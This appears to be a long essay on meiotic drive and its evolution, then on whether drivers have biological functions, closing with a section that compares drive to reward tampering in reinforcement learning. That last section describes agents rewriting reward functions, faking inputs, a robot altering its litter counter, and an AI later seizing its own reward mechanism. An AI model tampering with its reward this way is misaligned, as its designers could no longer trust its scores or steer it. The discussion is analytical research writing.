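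How drive affects an allele near the driver depends on which of the two homologous chromosomes carries it. If a heterozygote passes the driver to a fraction m of its offspring, and crossovers separate a gene from the driver with probability r, then an allele of that gene that starts on the driver's chromosome reaches a fraction m(1 − r) + (1 − m)r of the offspring. When m = 0.95, this is 95% for an allele right beside the driver, 86% at r = 0.1 and 50% for an unlinked gene. Alleles close to the driver on its chromosome therefore benefit from drive too, and a mutation there that strengthens the drive can spread with it.

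The Sex Ratio driver of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, the X driver that has lasted for more than a million years, seems to have picked up such a mutation. According to *Mitotic exchange in female germline stem cells*, one region of the chromosome causes weak drive, and a second region, which cannot cause drive by itself, raises it to nearly 100%.

Alleles near the ordinary allele, on the rival chromosome, lose from drive. In Veller's example, a suppressor right beside the ordinary allele has an advantage of about 2.5%, 20 times that of an unlinked one. A suppressor that arises beside D almost always disappears, because it stops the drive but remains linked to D and its harmful effects.

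With both possibilities included, a new suppressor at an unlinked place is 2δ times as likely to become established as one right beside the driver. In the example that is only a tenth as likely, but many more genes are unlinked. If a species had n chromosomes of equal size and no crossovers, suppressors would usually be unlinked when n > 1 + 1/(2δ), or at least 12 chromosomes in this case. For a driver with m = 0.95 in males only, δ averages 0.45 over the two sexes, and three chromosomes would be enough. Leigh's majority is thus more likely to supply the suppressor when drive is strong. If suppression itself reduces fitness, the balance shifts back towards linked genes, because the reduction removes a larger share of the unlinked suppressor's small advantage.

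### Why is segregation usually fair?

Suppressors act against particular drivers, but segregation is fair for nearly all genes in nearly all sexual species studied. Theorists have tried to explain this by studying modifiers, genes that alter how the alleles of another gene segregate. Liberman (1976) found in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive* that fair segregation was never stable against linked modifiers. A modifier that favors one of two alleles can spread by staying on the same chromosome as that allele.

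Ilan Eshel showed in 1985 that selection on unlinked modifiers, by contrast, always moves segregation back towards one half. Veller explains that this happens because unlinked modifiers share the harm a bias causes but are not consistently inherited with the allele that benefits. The result gave Leigh's argument a firm mathematical basis, but Eshel assumed that a modifier has the same effect in both sexes.

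*Why Mendelian segregation* (2006) reports that the result fails without that assumption. In a model by Úbeda and Haig, where the bias can differ between males and females, selection favors departures from fair segregation. This could happen if heterozygotes are the fittest. When two heterozygotes mate and segregation is fair, half of their offspring are heterozygotes. If the father passed on only one allele and the mother only the other, all of their offspring would be heterozygotes. Even biases of 60% in opposite directions would raise the fraction to 52%, which benefits unlinked genes too. In *Adaptive meiotic drive in selfing populations with heterozygote advantage*, Brud (2022) derives conditions under which selection favors unfair segregation in self-fertilizing populations.

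Leigh's majority can explain why genomes resist harmful drivers, but not fully why segregation is fair almost everywhere. Meiosis itself may also make drive difficult. *Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering* (Ågren, Haig and McCoy, 2022) compares meiosis to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose the rules of a society as if they did not know their own place in it. Under fair meiosis, a gene copy has the same chance of reaching a gamete whatever it does. The comparison explains well why fair meiosis is useful, but less well what keeps it fair.

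The two divisions of meiosis may provide some protection against drivers. A driver could target other spores by position, for example by harming the spore that separated from its own in the second division. Whether that spore has the rival allele depends on crossovers. In Haig (2010), *Games in Tetrads*, the driver's prospects are worst when the two alleles separate at the second division in two thirds of cases. Each of the other three spores then has a one-in-three chance of carrying the driver, so position does not predict which two carry the rival allele.

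### Crossovers against drivers, inversions against crossovers

Haig and Grafen (1991) proposed in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive* that selection favors genes that increase crossing over because crossovers break up drive systems. Crossing over works against drivers such as SD, which need a killer gene and an insensitive target on the same chromosome. If crossovers separate the two with probability r, each copy of the intact pair leaves about 2m(1 − c)(1 − r) copies while it is rare. Without these crossovers, the driver with m = 0.95 and c = 0.4 multiplies by 1.14 each generation, but it declines when r exceeds about 12%.

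An inversion can protect the pairing of killer and target by making crossovers between them rare. Haig describes the result as a race. Selection on unlinked genes favors more crossing over between the two, while an inversion that happens to keep them together can spread with the driver.

Drivers have often won this race. Presgraves and colleagues report five inversions in the t-haplotype and two in Ab10, the driving chromosome of maize. The Sex Ratio inversions cover more than two thirds of the X chromosome and over 2,100 genes. Tao and colleagues point out that X drivers need no inversion to keep them apart from the Y, because the X and Y already exchange little or no DNA.

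Ågren and colleagues suggest that crossing over may explain why SD is so rare in the wild. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because many SD chromosomes have inversions and Chang and colleagues found widespread suppression in North Carolina.

Crossovers do not protect against single-gene drivers such as the *wtf* genes of fission yeast. *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* reports that this family has lasted more than 100 million years, although biologists had expected drivers to be short-lived. Presgraves and colleagues attribute this partly to *wtf* genes moving to new places in the genome, where they can drive again.

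More crossing over can even help some drivers. Haig models spores that affect each other in pairs and finds conditions under which selection on unlinked genes makes a driver more common. This happens when spores do better on average in mixed pairs, each with a driver and a rival, than in matching pairs. Changes in crossing over that produce more mixed pairs then benefit both the driver and unlinked genes.

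An inversion also hurts the driver in the long term, because harmful mutations build up without crossovers. Two copies of the same inverted chromosome can still cross over with each other, but few organisms have two copies of a rare driver, and two copies of many t-haplotypes are lethal. Presgraves and colleagues report this build-up in SD, the t-haplotype and two other large drivers.

This mutational load may limit a driver when suppressors do not. Price and colleagues compared *D. pseudoobscura* females with zero, one or two copies of the Sex Ratio chromosome in the same genetic background. Females with two copies had fewer than half as many offspring as the others. The experiment cannot distinguish harm caused by the driving genes from harm caused by other mutations in the inversions.

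### Ancient drivers without suppressors

The Sex Ratio chromosome and the t-haplotype are the hardest cases for Leigh's argument. Both are ancient and harmful, yet Presgraves and colleagues know of no suppressor for either, though they cite a 1986 paper by Gummere and colleagues as a possible exception for the t-haplotype. Price and colleagues consider five explanations for the lack of suppressors, focusing mainly on the fly's Sex Ratio chromosome.

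Geneticists are unlikely to have missed suppressors of Sex Ratio, because large surveys found none in the populations where suppressors should be easiest to find.

The driver also seems harmful enough to provoke suppression. If 30% of males have it, as near the US-Mexico border, and they father as many offspring as other males, only 35% of the next generation would be male. A son would then have about 1.86 times as many offspring as a daughter. A suppressor that gave a male with the driver equal numbers of sons and daughters would increase his expected number of grandchildren by about 43%. By this rough calculation, a rare suppressor with no harmful effects would become about 6% more common each generation. The figure would be lower if males with the driver did poorly in sperm competition, but selection for suppression should still be strong.

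*D. pseudoobscura* seems able to silence drivers, since its South American subspecies, *D. pseudoobscura bogotana*, has completely suppressed a younger driver called *Overdrive*. Bad luck is a weak explanation for why the older driver remains unsuppressed. Typical populations number in the hundreds of thousands and the flies have several generations a year, so a million years should have provided many chances for a suitable mutation.

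Price and colleagues find it more plausible that Sex Ratio has become unusually hard to suppress. In their account, earlier suppressors did evolve, but the inversions accumulated genes that overcame them, and the useless suppressors then disappeared. A new suppressor would have to overcome all of those genes. They acknowledge a problem with this explanation, since genes for evading suppressors should decay once there are no suppressors left to evade.

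Another difficulty is that if the second region of the Sex Ratio chromosome cannot cause drive by itself, a suppressor would need to disable only the first. Disabling the first region might still be hard, for example if its product resembled something the fly needs, but then the number of accumulated genes would not be the obstacle. Nobody yet knows how Sex Ratio kills sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so it is too early to say whether any single mutation could stop it.

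The rest of the genome may also have responded through behaviour, since Sex Ratio males do badly when females mate with several males. In laboratory populations with the driver, females quickly evolved to mate more often, and multiple mating made extinction less likely. Wild females mate with more males in the north, where Sex Ratio is rare, and a related species, *D. neotestacea*, shows the same pattern. Price and colleagues think the combination of multiple mating and harm to females with two copies may keep the driver at a stable frequency. But they do not know why northern females mate more often, and the driver may not be the reason.

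Rarity may explain the lack of suppressors better for the t-haplotype than for Sex Ratio. If about 6% of mice are carriers, the driver is on about 3% of chromosomes. Veller's formula gives an unlinked suppressor an advantage of only about 0.08% a generation, even if two copies of the driver are always lethal and heterozygous males pass it to 95% of their offspring. Chance would eliminate nearly all suppressor mutations, and a slight harmful effect would stop the rest from spreading. The true advantage is probably larger, because heterozygous mice also seem to reproduce less well. The t-haplotype may also have been much more common in the past, when selection for a suppressor would have been stronger, so its present rarity may not be the whole explanation.

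## Does a driver have a function, if functions are what traits were selected for?

Many philosophers of biology hold that a trait's function, or "selected-effect function", is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there now. This works well for hearts, which animals have because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. But some fruit flies have Segregation Distorter (SD) chromosomes because those chromosomes disabled rival sperm in earlier flies. The definition therefore seems to make disabling sperm the function of SD, and biologists would not normally call that the function of anything in a fly.

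### Why pumping is the heart's function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound. Doctors can listen to the sound for signs of disease, but it is a side effect, while pumping is the heart's function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition that separates functions from useful side effects. On his definition, a thing has the function of doing Z if it "is there because it does Z" and Z results from its being there. The sound is not the reason animals have hearts, so making it is not a function.

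Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, gives an example of a benefit that is only luck. Heat speeds up the development of fruit flies and, because of their metabolism, unavoidably leaves the adults smaller. Small flies dry out more easily. Where one Middle Eastern population lives, the hot places are also humid, so the flies are small where drying out is less of a risk. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same metabolism puts the flies at a disadvantage. Even in the Middle East, adjusting size to humidity is not a function of the metabolism, because the benefit does not explain why the flies have that metabolism.

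Wright's definition was too broad. A small rock in a stream might hold up a larger one, and the current would wash the small rock away if it didn't. The small rock would then be there because it holds up the large one, but that is hardly its function. Ruth Millikan avoided such cases by requiring a history of copying. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines the function of an organ as, roughly, something its ancestors did that helped to spread the genes responsible for it. The rock has no function in this sense because it is not a copy of earlier rocks that held things up.

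On this view, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it has the same history as a healthy heart. If molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood but have no function. Millikan accepts this result.

In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander defends a similar theory, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it. A common objection is that William Harvey identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that the theory describes what functions are, just as "H2O" describes what water is, and not what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Neander thinks it is a mistake to defend the theory by giving up conceptual analysis.

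The word "function" also has a sense that doesn't involve history. Robert Cummins used it for a part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system. Millikan notes that clouds have such a function in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. SD also has a role in any explanation of why some male flies pass on one chromosome much more often than the other. But this role doesn't explain why SD is there, so it doesn't settle whether SD has a function in the selected-effect sense.

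### Segregation Distorter as a counterexample

In 1994 Godfrey-Smith argued that SD fits the simple selected-effect definition. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller 1998) quotes his central claim: "disrupting meiosis is something that segregation distorter genes do, that explains their survival". SD genes are copies of earlier SD genes that competed with ordinary alleles and spread because of what they did to those alleles. The simple definition does not require the effect to be good for the fly. Godfrey-Smith thought this was a problem, because biologists reserve the word "function" for traits that are generally "helpful and constructive".

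Biologists are not entirely consistent in how they use "function". Gingell and McLean's 2020 paper on protamines has "the Function of Sd" in its title, though this may only mean what the gene does. How much usage matters also depends on the purpose of the definition. Biologists' reluctance to give SD a function is strong evidence against the simple version if the definition should capture what they mean. It matters less if the definition should identify a process in nature, as Millikan intends, and SD could then be an unfamiliar example of the same process.

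Godfrey-Smith's repair was to require a contribution to a larger system. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, gives the full definition. A thing has the function of doing F if it meets these conditions:

1. It belongs to a family of things copied from one another, such as human hearts.
2. Members of the family are components of "biologically real systems" of some type, such as human bodies.
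3. They exist now partly because past members succeeded under recent selection by contributing positively to the fitness of those systems.
4. Selection favored them because they did F, through a property that the copying preserved.

A heart meets all four conditions. SD fails the third if the larger system is the fly, because disabling sperm reduces male fertility.

But the system could also be the SD chromosome, which carries both the killer gene *Sd* and a short Responder block that protects the chromosome. *Sd* has certainly contributed to the success of that combination. If a group of genes that crossovers rarely separate is a biologically real system, then disabling rival sperm is a function for the chromosome, though not for the fly. The repair excludes SD only if we assume that the system must be an organism.

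Buller makes that decision explicit in two versions of the theory. In the strong theory, a trait has the function of producing an effect if that effect contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and selection favored the trait over alternatives for this reason. The weak theory doesn't require alternatives, only that the trait is hereditary and contributed to the ancestors' fitness, and so to its own reproduction.

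The strong and weak theories disagree about traits that have never varied. Suppose that every member of a species has always had the same enzyme for making gametes. There have been no variants to select among, so the enzyme has no function on the strong theory. On the weak theory it has one, because the ancestors needed it to reproduce. Buller prefers the weak theory, but neither theory gives SD a function. To contribute to fitness, a trait must play a causal part in survival, fertility, the number of offspring or success in mating, and SD's effect on sperm works against male fertility.

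Buller also suspects that the simple definition was only shorthand. Neander's longer formulation already requires that the effect contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, which includes effects on relatives. If Buller is right, SD is more a counterexample to a careless summary of the theory than to what its main defenders believed.

The simple definition and the strong theory differ over which terms of Price's equation matter. On the simple definition, the driver's effect on its rivals is a function if it explains the driver's net gain across both terms. The strong theory requires the effect to have made carriers more successful than organisms with alternatives, which would add to the selection term. The driver's effect instead makes carriers less successful, which subtracts from that term.

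Drive makes it harder to explain functions by selection history without mentioning goals, as some philosophers hoped to do. SD has the right kind of history, so if it has no function, history alone is not enough. The theory then also needs to require that the trait contribute to a goal, such as the organism's fitness. Stating this condition indirectly, for example by appealing to the functions of individual organisms, does not remove the need for it.

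This is a good objection to the simple definition, but the extra condition need not involve a goal in any troubling sense. Buller explains a contribution to fitness as a causal role in survival and reproduction, which requires no purposes. However, selection history does not provide a reason to measure fitness for the fly instead of the SD chromosome.

### Functions for the element

Parasites show that a trait can have a function without helping the organism in which it appears. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru discusses rodents infected with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a microscopic parasite that reproduces in cats. These rodents seek out cats, which eat them. This behaviour has a function for the parasite, because it gets the parasite into a cat, but it has none for the rodent. Similarly, the failure of DNA packing in an SD male occurs in the fly's own sperm but benefits SD.

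The comparison is imperfect because *Toxoplasma* is an organism and SD is a piece of the fly's genome. Garson (2022), in *Do Transposable Elements Have Functions of Their Very Own?*, considers whether pieces of DNA can nevertheless have parts with functions. A zebra's stripes have a function, but we do not normally say that the zebra has one. Similarly, the question for a transposable element is whether something it contains or does has the function of helping it multiply in the genome.

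Garson starts from the selected-effect theory but adds that selection creates functions only in a population, meaning a group of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of surviving or multiplying. This condition excludes cases like clay crystals, which grow in layers, split, and pass on the pattern of their layers to the pieces. Some patterns may make crystals grow and split faster, and so become more common, yet nobody would say that a crystal malfunctions when it fails to split. If the supply of material is ample, one crystal's growth doesn't affect another's, so the crystals don't form a population.

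Critics replied that rocks tumbling down a mountain also affect one another, because harder ones help break softer ones. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson therefore specifies that members of a population must affect one another through their use of common resources, which excludes the rocks because they do not compete for anything. This version does not require reproduction, so it also covers behaviours that an individual keeps through trial and error.

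Transposable elements may compete for safe places to insert themselves, for the cell's copying machinery, or for escape from the host's defences. Garson's main example involves two families, R1 and R2, that insert themselves into the same gene in insects and other animals. R1 appears to keep R2 out by changing the shape of the nearby DNA. If this helped R1 to multiply at R2's expense, blocking R2 is a function of that change. Garson is cautious about the example because the two families have evolved separately for millions of years, so their competition may be more like that between two species, such as coyotes and bobcats, than between variants within one species.

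Drivers seem to satisfy the definition better than R1 does. An SD chromosome and an ordinary chromosome 2 are versions of the same chromosome that compete for places in the next generation. The shared resource is even easier to identify in female meiosis, where four products compete for one egg. By Garson's definition, then, disabling rival sperm is a function of *Sd* for the SD chromosome, and pulling knobs towards the egg is a function of the maize kinesins for Ab10.

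An X driver is a little harder to classify, since the X and Y exchange almost no DNA and may be too different to count as the same type. But a driving X also competes with the ordinary X chromosomes in the population, and it leaves more copies than they do because it disables Y-bearing sperm. Disabling those sperm can therefore count as its function.

If alleles form populations, ordinary genes can have functions of this kind too. A gene that helps the heart pump, for example, also spreads at the expense of alleles that do this less well. With fair transmission, the gene gains by helping the animal, so there is rarely any reason to distinguish the gene's benefit from the animal's. Drive separates the two benefits because a driver can spread without helping the animal.

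### A driver without rivals

Theories that give the same answer for an active driver can give different answers for one that has reached fixation. A neutral gene carried along beside a driver is a useful comparison because it may spread just as fast without doing anything to cause its own spread. The table shows whether each theory assigns a function to the driver's effect on its rivals, or to anything the neutral gene does.

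| Theory | Active driver | Fixed driver without rivals | Linked neutral gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple selected effect, with no time limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buller's strong and weak theories | No | No | No |
| Recent selection, applied to competing alleles | Yes | Only while the selection is recent | No |
| Schwartz's continuing usefulness, applied to competing alleles | Yes | Not once drive has long stopped | No |
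| Garson's populations | Yes | Depends on how recent the competition must be | No |

Once the driver R2d2 was fixed in one of the mouse crosses, no mouse there had a rival allele, and the bias stopped. R2d2 was still there because of its earlier drive, so on the simple theory its function is still to bias transmission, even though it has nothing left to bias. A fire alarm likewise has a function in a building that never catches fire.

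Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths both hold that a trait has a function only if it was selected for recently, partly because some traits have lost their use. The ancestors of cave animals used their eyes to see, but biologists do not say that seeing is still the function of those eyes in the dark. Godfrey-Smith does not say how recent the selection must be. Griffiths counts selection within a period long enough for mutation to produce alternatives and for a useless trait to begin to decay. A driver that became fixed a few generations ago would meet the requirement of recent selection, and one that became fixed long ago would probably not.

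This approach has trouble with useful traits, which can also run out of competing variants. If no hereditary heart defects have appeared in a species recently, selection has not recently favored hearts for pumping. Schwartz points out that selection can itself reduce variation in important traits by favoring development that resists the effects of mutations.

Even when variants do appear, selection may remove them for another reason. Researchers expected the mouse gene *Syk* to matter for certain immune cells, but most mice without it died before or soon after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain *Syk* for its role in the embryo rather than in immunity. Biologists seldom have enough evidence to rule out such possibilities, but they confidently assign functions anyway. Griffiths partly avoids the problem by including selection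 that would have occurred if mutation had not been unusually slow.

Schwartz proposes a different test for whether a trait has the function of doing F. Selection must have favored the trait for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and doing F must recently have helped organisms to survive and reproduce. A heart passes even if every animal has an equally good one, because it still pumps blood. Schwartz's test requires a benefit to organisms, so SD never passes. If we require a benefit to the allele instead, an active driver passes, but a long-fixed one no longer gains anything from its effect on rivals, so it fails, as a cave animal's eye does. This seems the best answer to the puzzle.

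Some drivers complicate this answer because mutation can create new alleles for them to drive against. Suppose that every cell in a yeast population has the same *wtf* driver, and a mutation completely destroys one copy. When a cell with the broken copy mates with an ordinary cell, the spores that inherit the broken copy have no antidote and die, so drive resumes and removes the mutation. Under Griffiths's version, this driver could therefore keep its function during long periods without such mutations.

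Spores with a mutation that destroys only the poison still make the antidote, so they survive. Selection should therefore preserve the antidote more strongly than the poison, which fits the discovery of *wtf* genes that appear to make only an antidote. SD does not protect itself in the same way, because a chromosome with a short Responder block is still protected from other copies of *Sd* if a mutation breaks its own.

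The yeast antidote may even have a function for the organism. As long as every cell makes the poison, every spore needs the antidote to survive. The antidote is hereditary and helped each spore's ancestors survive, which is enough for a function under Buller's weak theory. But spores need it only because the driver also brought the poison. A yeast spore can grow into an independent cell, so it is more plausibly an organism than a fly's sperm is. That makes it harder in yeast to separate what helps the driver from what helps the organism carrying it.

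### Telling a driver from its passengers

A neutral allele right beside a driver has no function under any of the theories, because it succeeds because of where it is and not because of any effect it produces.

Buller makes the same point with polar bears, whose warm coats are also heavy. The same bears have both traits, so the traits have the same average fitness, but the warmth helped the bears survive and the weight did not. In Elliott Sober's terms, there was selection *for* warm coats and only selection *of* heavy ones. Among chromosomes, there is selection *for* the driver and only selection *of* the neutral allele beside it.

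Geneticists therefore cannot tell which genes have functions from rising frequencies alone. They have to separate the genes and see what changes. When Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues did this for SD-Mal, *Sd* did not drive without the inversions, so something in or very near the inverted region can also have a function for SD. Harmful mutations that have merely accumulated in the same region are carried along without having one.

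### Selection at several levels

A trait can help one thing and harm another when selection acts at more than one level. In insects called water striders, selection may favor sexual aggression among individuals but act against it among groups. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's theory can give the same trait contrary functions. Garson accepts this but replies that the traditional theory does too, because it also recognizes selection at several levels. With SD, the conflict is between different traits. The proteins that pack sperm DNA have the function of producing working sperm, and *Sd* interferes with them.

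Debates about how much of the genome is functional have often overlooked who benefits. In 2012 the ENCODE project announced that 80% of the human genome has a "biochemical function". Elliott, Linquist and Gregory (2014), in *Conceptual and empirical challenges of ascribing functions to transposable elements*, argue that the project misused a causal-role notion of function. They also distinguish an element's origin from its persistence, and accidental benefits to an organism from functional ones. An element may spread through a genome because it copies itself, and one of its copies may later help the organism. That help becomes a function for the organism only if selection then favors the copy because of it.

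Molecular geneticists sometimes suggest that such elements are useful because they speed up evolution. Brunet and Doolittle (2015), in *Multilevel Selection Theory and the Evolutionary Functions of Transposable Elements*, reinterpret this as a claim about selection among species or larger groups. Doolittle (2022), in *All about levels*, develops the idea, proposing that elements first become common through selection within genomes, but that selection among species might help explain why whole families of them persist. Doolittle presents this as a possible, testable explanation. Showing that the elements create useful variation would not be enough, since species with the elements would also need to have lasted longer or multiplied more because of that variation.

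Meiotic drivers are unlikely to have a function at the population level. X drivers and t-haplotypes can wipe out the populations they take over, so selection among populations probably limits these drivers instead of maintaining them. The best case that an active driver has a function is therefore at the level of competing alleles, where its effect on the other alleles explains its success.

Disabling rival sperm is thus a function for the SD chromosome, if competing chromosomes can have functions at all, but not for the fly. If a suppressor restores the rival sperm, the male's testes are doing what selection favored them for, but *Sd* is not. *Sd* still has its function even though it can no longer perform it, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

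## Is drive evolution's version of reward tampering?

SD chromosomes exist because they disabled rival sperm in the past. To call this reward tampering, we need to define tampering without reference to intentions and decide what evolution's "reward" is.

### How agent theory defines tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intend. An agent tampers if it inappropriately influences the reward process, so that the observed reward no longer tracks the intended task.

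The reward process usually includes a reward function, a program that turns information about the world into a number. Let S be the state of the world, Θ the program's current settings and Θ* the settings the designers intend. The agent observes R(S; Θ), while the intended reward is R(S; Θ*). The designers assume, for example, that the agent won't edit the program or corrupt the feedback that trains it. In reward function tampering, the agent changes Θ by violating one of these assumptions.

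Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward tampering with an agent that pushes objects around a grid. The designers intend a reward of +1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock, but the agent can switch these values by standing on certain tiles. With one diamond and two rocks, an agent that sets both values to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

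An agent can also corrupt the information the program receives without changing the program itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. This is input tampering, a category researchers still use. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) applies it to a falsified report and a hidden observation.

Most gaming, unlike reward tampering, leaves the process that assigns rewards unchanged. If the designers have mistakenly given some state too high a reward, an agent can collect that reward. The litter robot does this when it picks up the same litter twice.

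Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so raises its observed reward. This definition doesn't require the agent to understand what it is doing, and they leave open how much reasoning an agent needs to exploit such an opportunity.

But the definition does require a standard for comparison. An observer who didn't know which tiles represent the reward function and what the designers assumed would see only an agent that walks across some tiles and then scores well. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that reward function tampering cannot be identified in the usual model of an agent and its environment, which has only one reward function and no record of what anyone intended.

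### A criterion based on selection

Under the selected-effect criterion, a behaviour is tampering if it interferes with the reward process and training or selection retained it because that interference raised reward. The system doesn't have to represent reward.

A simple learning rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the litter robot alters its counter with probability p and otherwise picks up litter. After each choice, training moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction αr of the way towards 1, where r is the reward (between 0 and 1) and α is the learning rate. Altering the counter earns r₁ and picking up litter earns r₂.

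With probability p the robot alters the counter, and p then rises by αr₁(1 − p). With probability 1 − p it picks up litter, and p falls by αr₂p. The average change in p is therefore

αp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

With α = 0.1, r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0.2 and p = 0.01, altering the counter becomes about 8% more likely with each choice. The rule doesn't depend on what the robot knows about counters or rewards. Selection between two types of asexual organism has the same form. If one type has frequency p, the change in p is p(1 − p) times the difference in the two types' average numbers of offspring, divided by the population average.

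The interference has to affect the reward that training uses. If the robot changes only a display of the count, and training takes the number from somewhere else, r₁ doesn't rise and the change doesn't reinforce the behaviour.

It can be hard to show that a behaviour persists because of its effect on reward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents solved their task in only 4 of 20 training runs when they had a reset action that allowed tampering, compared with 20 of 20 when they didn't. Yet late in training, the agents with the reset action used it less often than if they had chosen actions at random.

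The behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, applies similar reasoning to advanced AI systems. It treats a system's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. Predicting which patterns will last therefore involves tracing how their actions affect their own later influence.

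Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this model to describe three kinds of motivation that could score about equally well in training. An AI might pursue reward, or something closely tied to being selected. It might seek high scores only as a means to a long-term goal. Or it might have a set of narrower motivations that happen to score well together. If training strengthened counter-altering because it raised reward, the behaviour meets the criterion in all three cases.

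The AI's motivation still matters for predicting what it will do next, because the criterion explains why a behaviour exists but not how it will generalize. A robot that pursues reward might look for a way to alter a new kind of counter, while a robot with a narrow habit might not recognize the opportunity.

The selected-effect criterion also misses some tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that has no chance to tamper during training but later works out that a particular mechanism produced its past rewards, and that it could control this mechanism. If the AI then does so, it tampers by Everitt and colleagues' definition, but the criterion doesn't cover the act because training never rewarded it. The criterion is best understood as a test for the kind of tampering that builds up through its own success. Natural selection could produce only this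 kind, because it has no foresight.

### Can training give a behaviour a function?

Under the criterion, training can explain why a system has a behaviour, much as natural selection explains why animals have hearts. Philosophers have debated a closely related question in discussing whether the internal states of AI systems represent anything.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection. Configurations of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) are more likely to persist if they reduce prediction error, just as traits are more likely to persist if they raise fitness. On this view, the trained weights have functions because of what training selected them to do.

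Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are less sure that training involves the right kind of selection, but they point out that some prominent theories require only learning. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training favours answers like those they ranked highly. People often rank answers partly for truthfulness, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model acquires the function of producing true statements.

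That conclusion seems too generous if the people ranking the answers make systematic mistakes. Training then favours answers that look true to them, and on a strict selected-effect account the function would be to produce such answers. The account is also useful for identifying tampering, because it defines function by what actually raised reward rather than by what the designers hoped would raise it.

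Training usually adjusts one network, while natural selection acts on a population. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the network's random initial weights as the counterpart of variation. Training strengthens the useful patterns among these weights and weakens the others, which the paper calls a strong and highly directed form of selection. Garson's account of functions also covers behaviours that one individual keeps through trial and error, provided they compete for a common resource. The robot's two actions compete, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

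*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that an AI system's function comes from what people design, deploy or use it to do, not from its training history. On this account, a component's function is its contribution to that use, even if the engineers don't understand the component. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates, so forming the plates is the minerals' function, although the Romans knew nothing about them.

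This is a plausible account of what engineers want to know about a component, but both kinds of function matter for tampering. The robot's use gives it the function of clearing litter, while its training history explains why it alters the counter. Tampering occurs when a behaviour persists because it broke the connection between these two kinds of function. Evolution has a selection history, but no obvious counterpart to the people who want the litter cleared.

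### Two readings of evolution's reward

On one reading, evolution's reward is the number of copies a gene leaves, so a driver scores well and there is nothing to tamper with. The driver in the earlier example had m = 0.95 and c = 0.4, so each copy left 1.14 copies on average. An allele that makes its carriers 10% more fertile leaves 1.10 copies under fair transmission. Both spread because each copy leaves more than one copy on average, and the driver spreads faster.

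This reading matches the way population geneticists calculate changes in frequency, but the score has to be success relative to rivals rather than number of copies. Suppose that an allele rises from 1% to 100% while the population collapses from a million organisms to 5,000. With two alleles per organism, the number of copies falls from 20,000 to 10,000, yet selection favoured the allele, since its frequency rose. If the score is relative success, whatever spreads through selection has a high score by definition. Tampering is then impossible, but only because this reading leaves no standard that a gene could violate.

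In the other reading, the organism's reproductive success is the reward and meiosis is the process that shares out the credit. Geneticists often describe fair segregation in similar terms. Bravo Núñez and colleagues write that it gives each allele "a fair chance to be tested", and *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes drivers as elements that "subvert the fairness of meiosis".

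Describing drive as reward tampering fits the notation of Everitt and colleagues quite well. Let S be the carrier's number of offspring and Θ the share that inherits the allele. The reward is then the number of copies passed on, R(S; Θ) = S × Θ, and the intended share is Θ* = 1/2. An ordinary organism has 2 offspring, while a carrier of the driver has 1.2. Fair sharing would give the driver 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 copies, but 95% of the offspring inherit it, so it gets 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14. The fertility allele raises S to 2.2 and leaves Θ at 1/2, so it gets its fair share of 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.10 copies.

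A driver resembles an agent that tampers with its reward function, because it changes how success turns into credit. It is unlike an agent fooling itself with fake diamonds on its camera lens, because every copy of the driver in the next generation is real. In both tampering and drive, the altered score determines what becomes more common.

The second reading is more useful for explaining why organisms are well adapted. But nothing about evolution makes either reading the correct one, and drive counts as tampering only under the second.

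### Six cases

On the second reading, a gene or trait tampers if it interferes with how reproductive success is divided among an organism's genes, and if selection kept it because that interference increased its transmission.

SD meets both conditions. The evidence that it persists because of its drive is good but not perfect, since active drive did not increase the total number of copies in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. But without a transmission advantage at some time or place, it would be very hard to explain why such a harmful chromosome occurs in nearly every natural population of the species.

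An X-chromosome driver also meets these conditions. It spreads because more than half of a male's offspring inherit his X, which produces an excess of daughters.

Transposable elements are harder to classify. Clark and Akera use "drive" broadly, to cover three routes to extra transmission: reducing the transmission of competitors, moving towards the cells that form the next generation, and replicating more than once per cell division. Transposable elements take the last route, adding copies elsewhere in the genome while meiosis still shares out each chromosome fairly. They have tampered if the rules require each gene to replicate only once per cell division, but not if the rules cover only meiosis. The verdict under Everitt and colleagues' definition also depends on which conditions the designers assumed.

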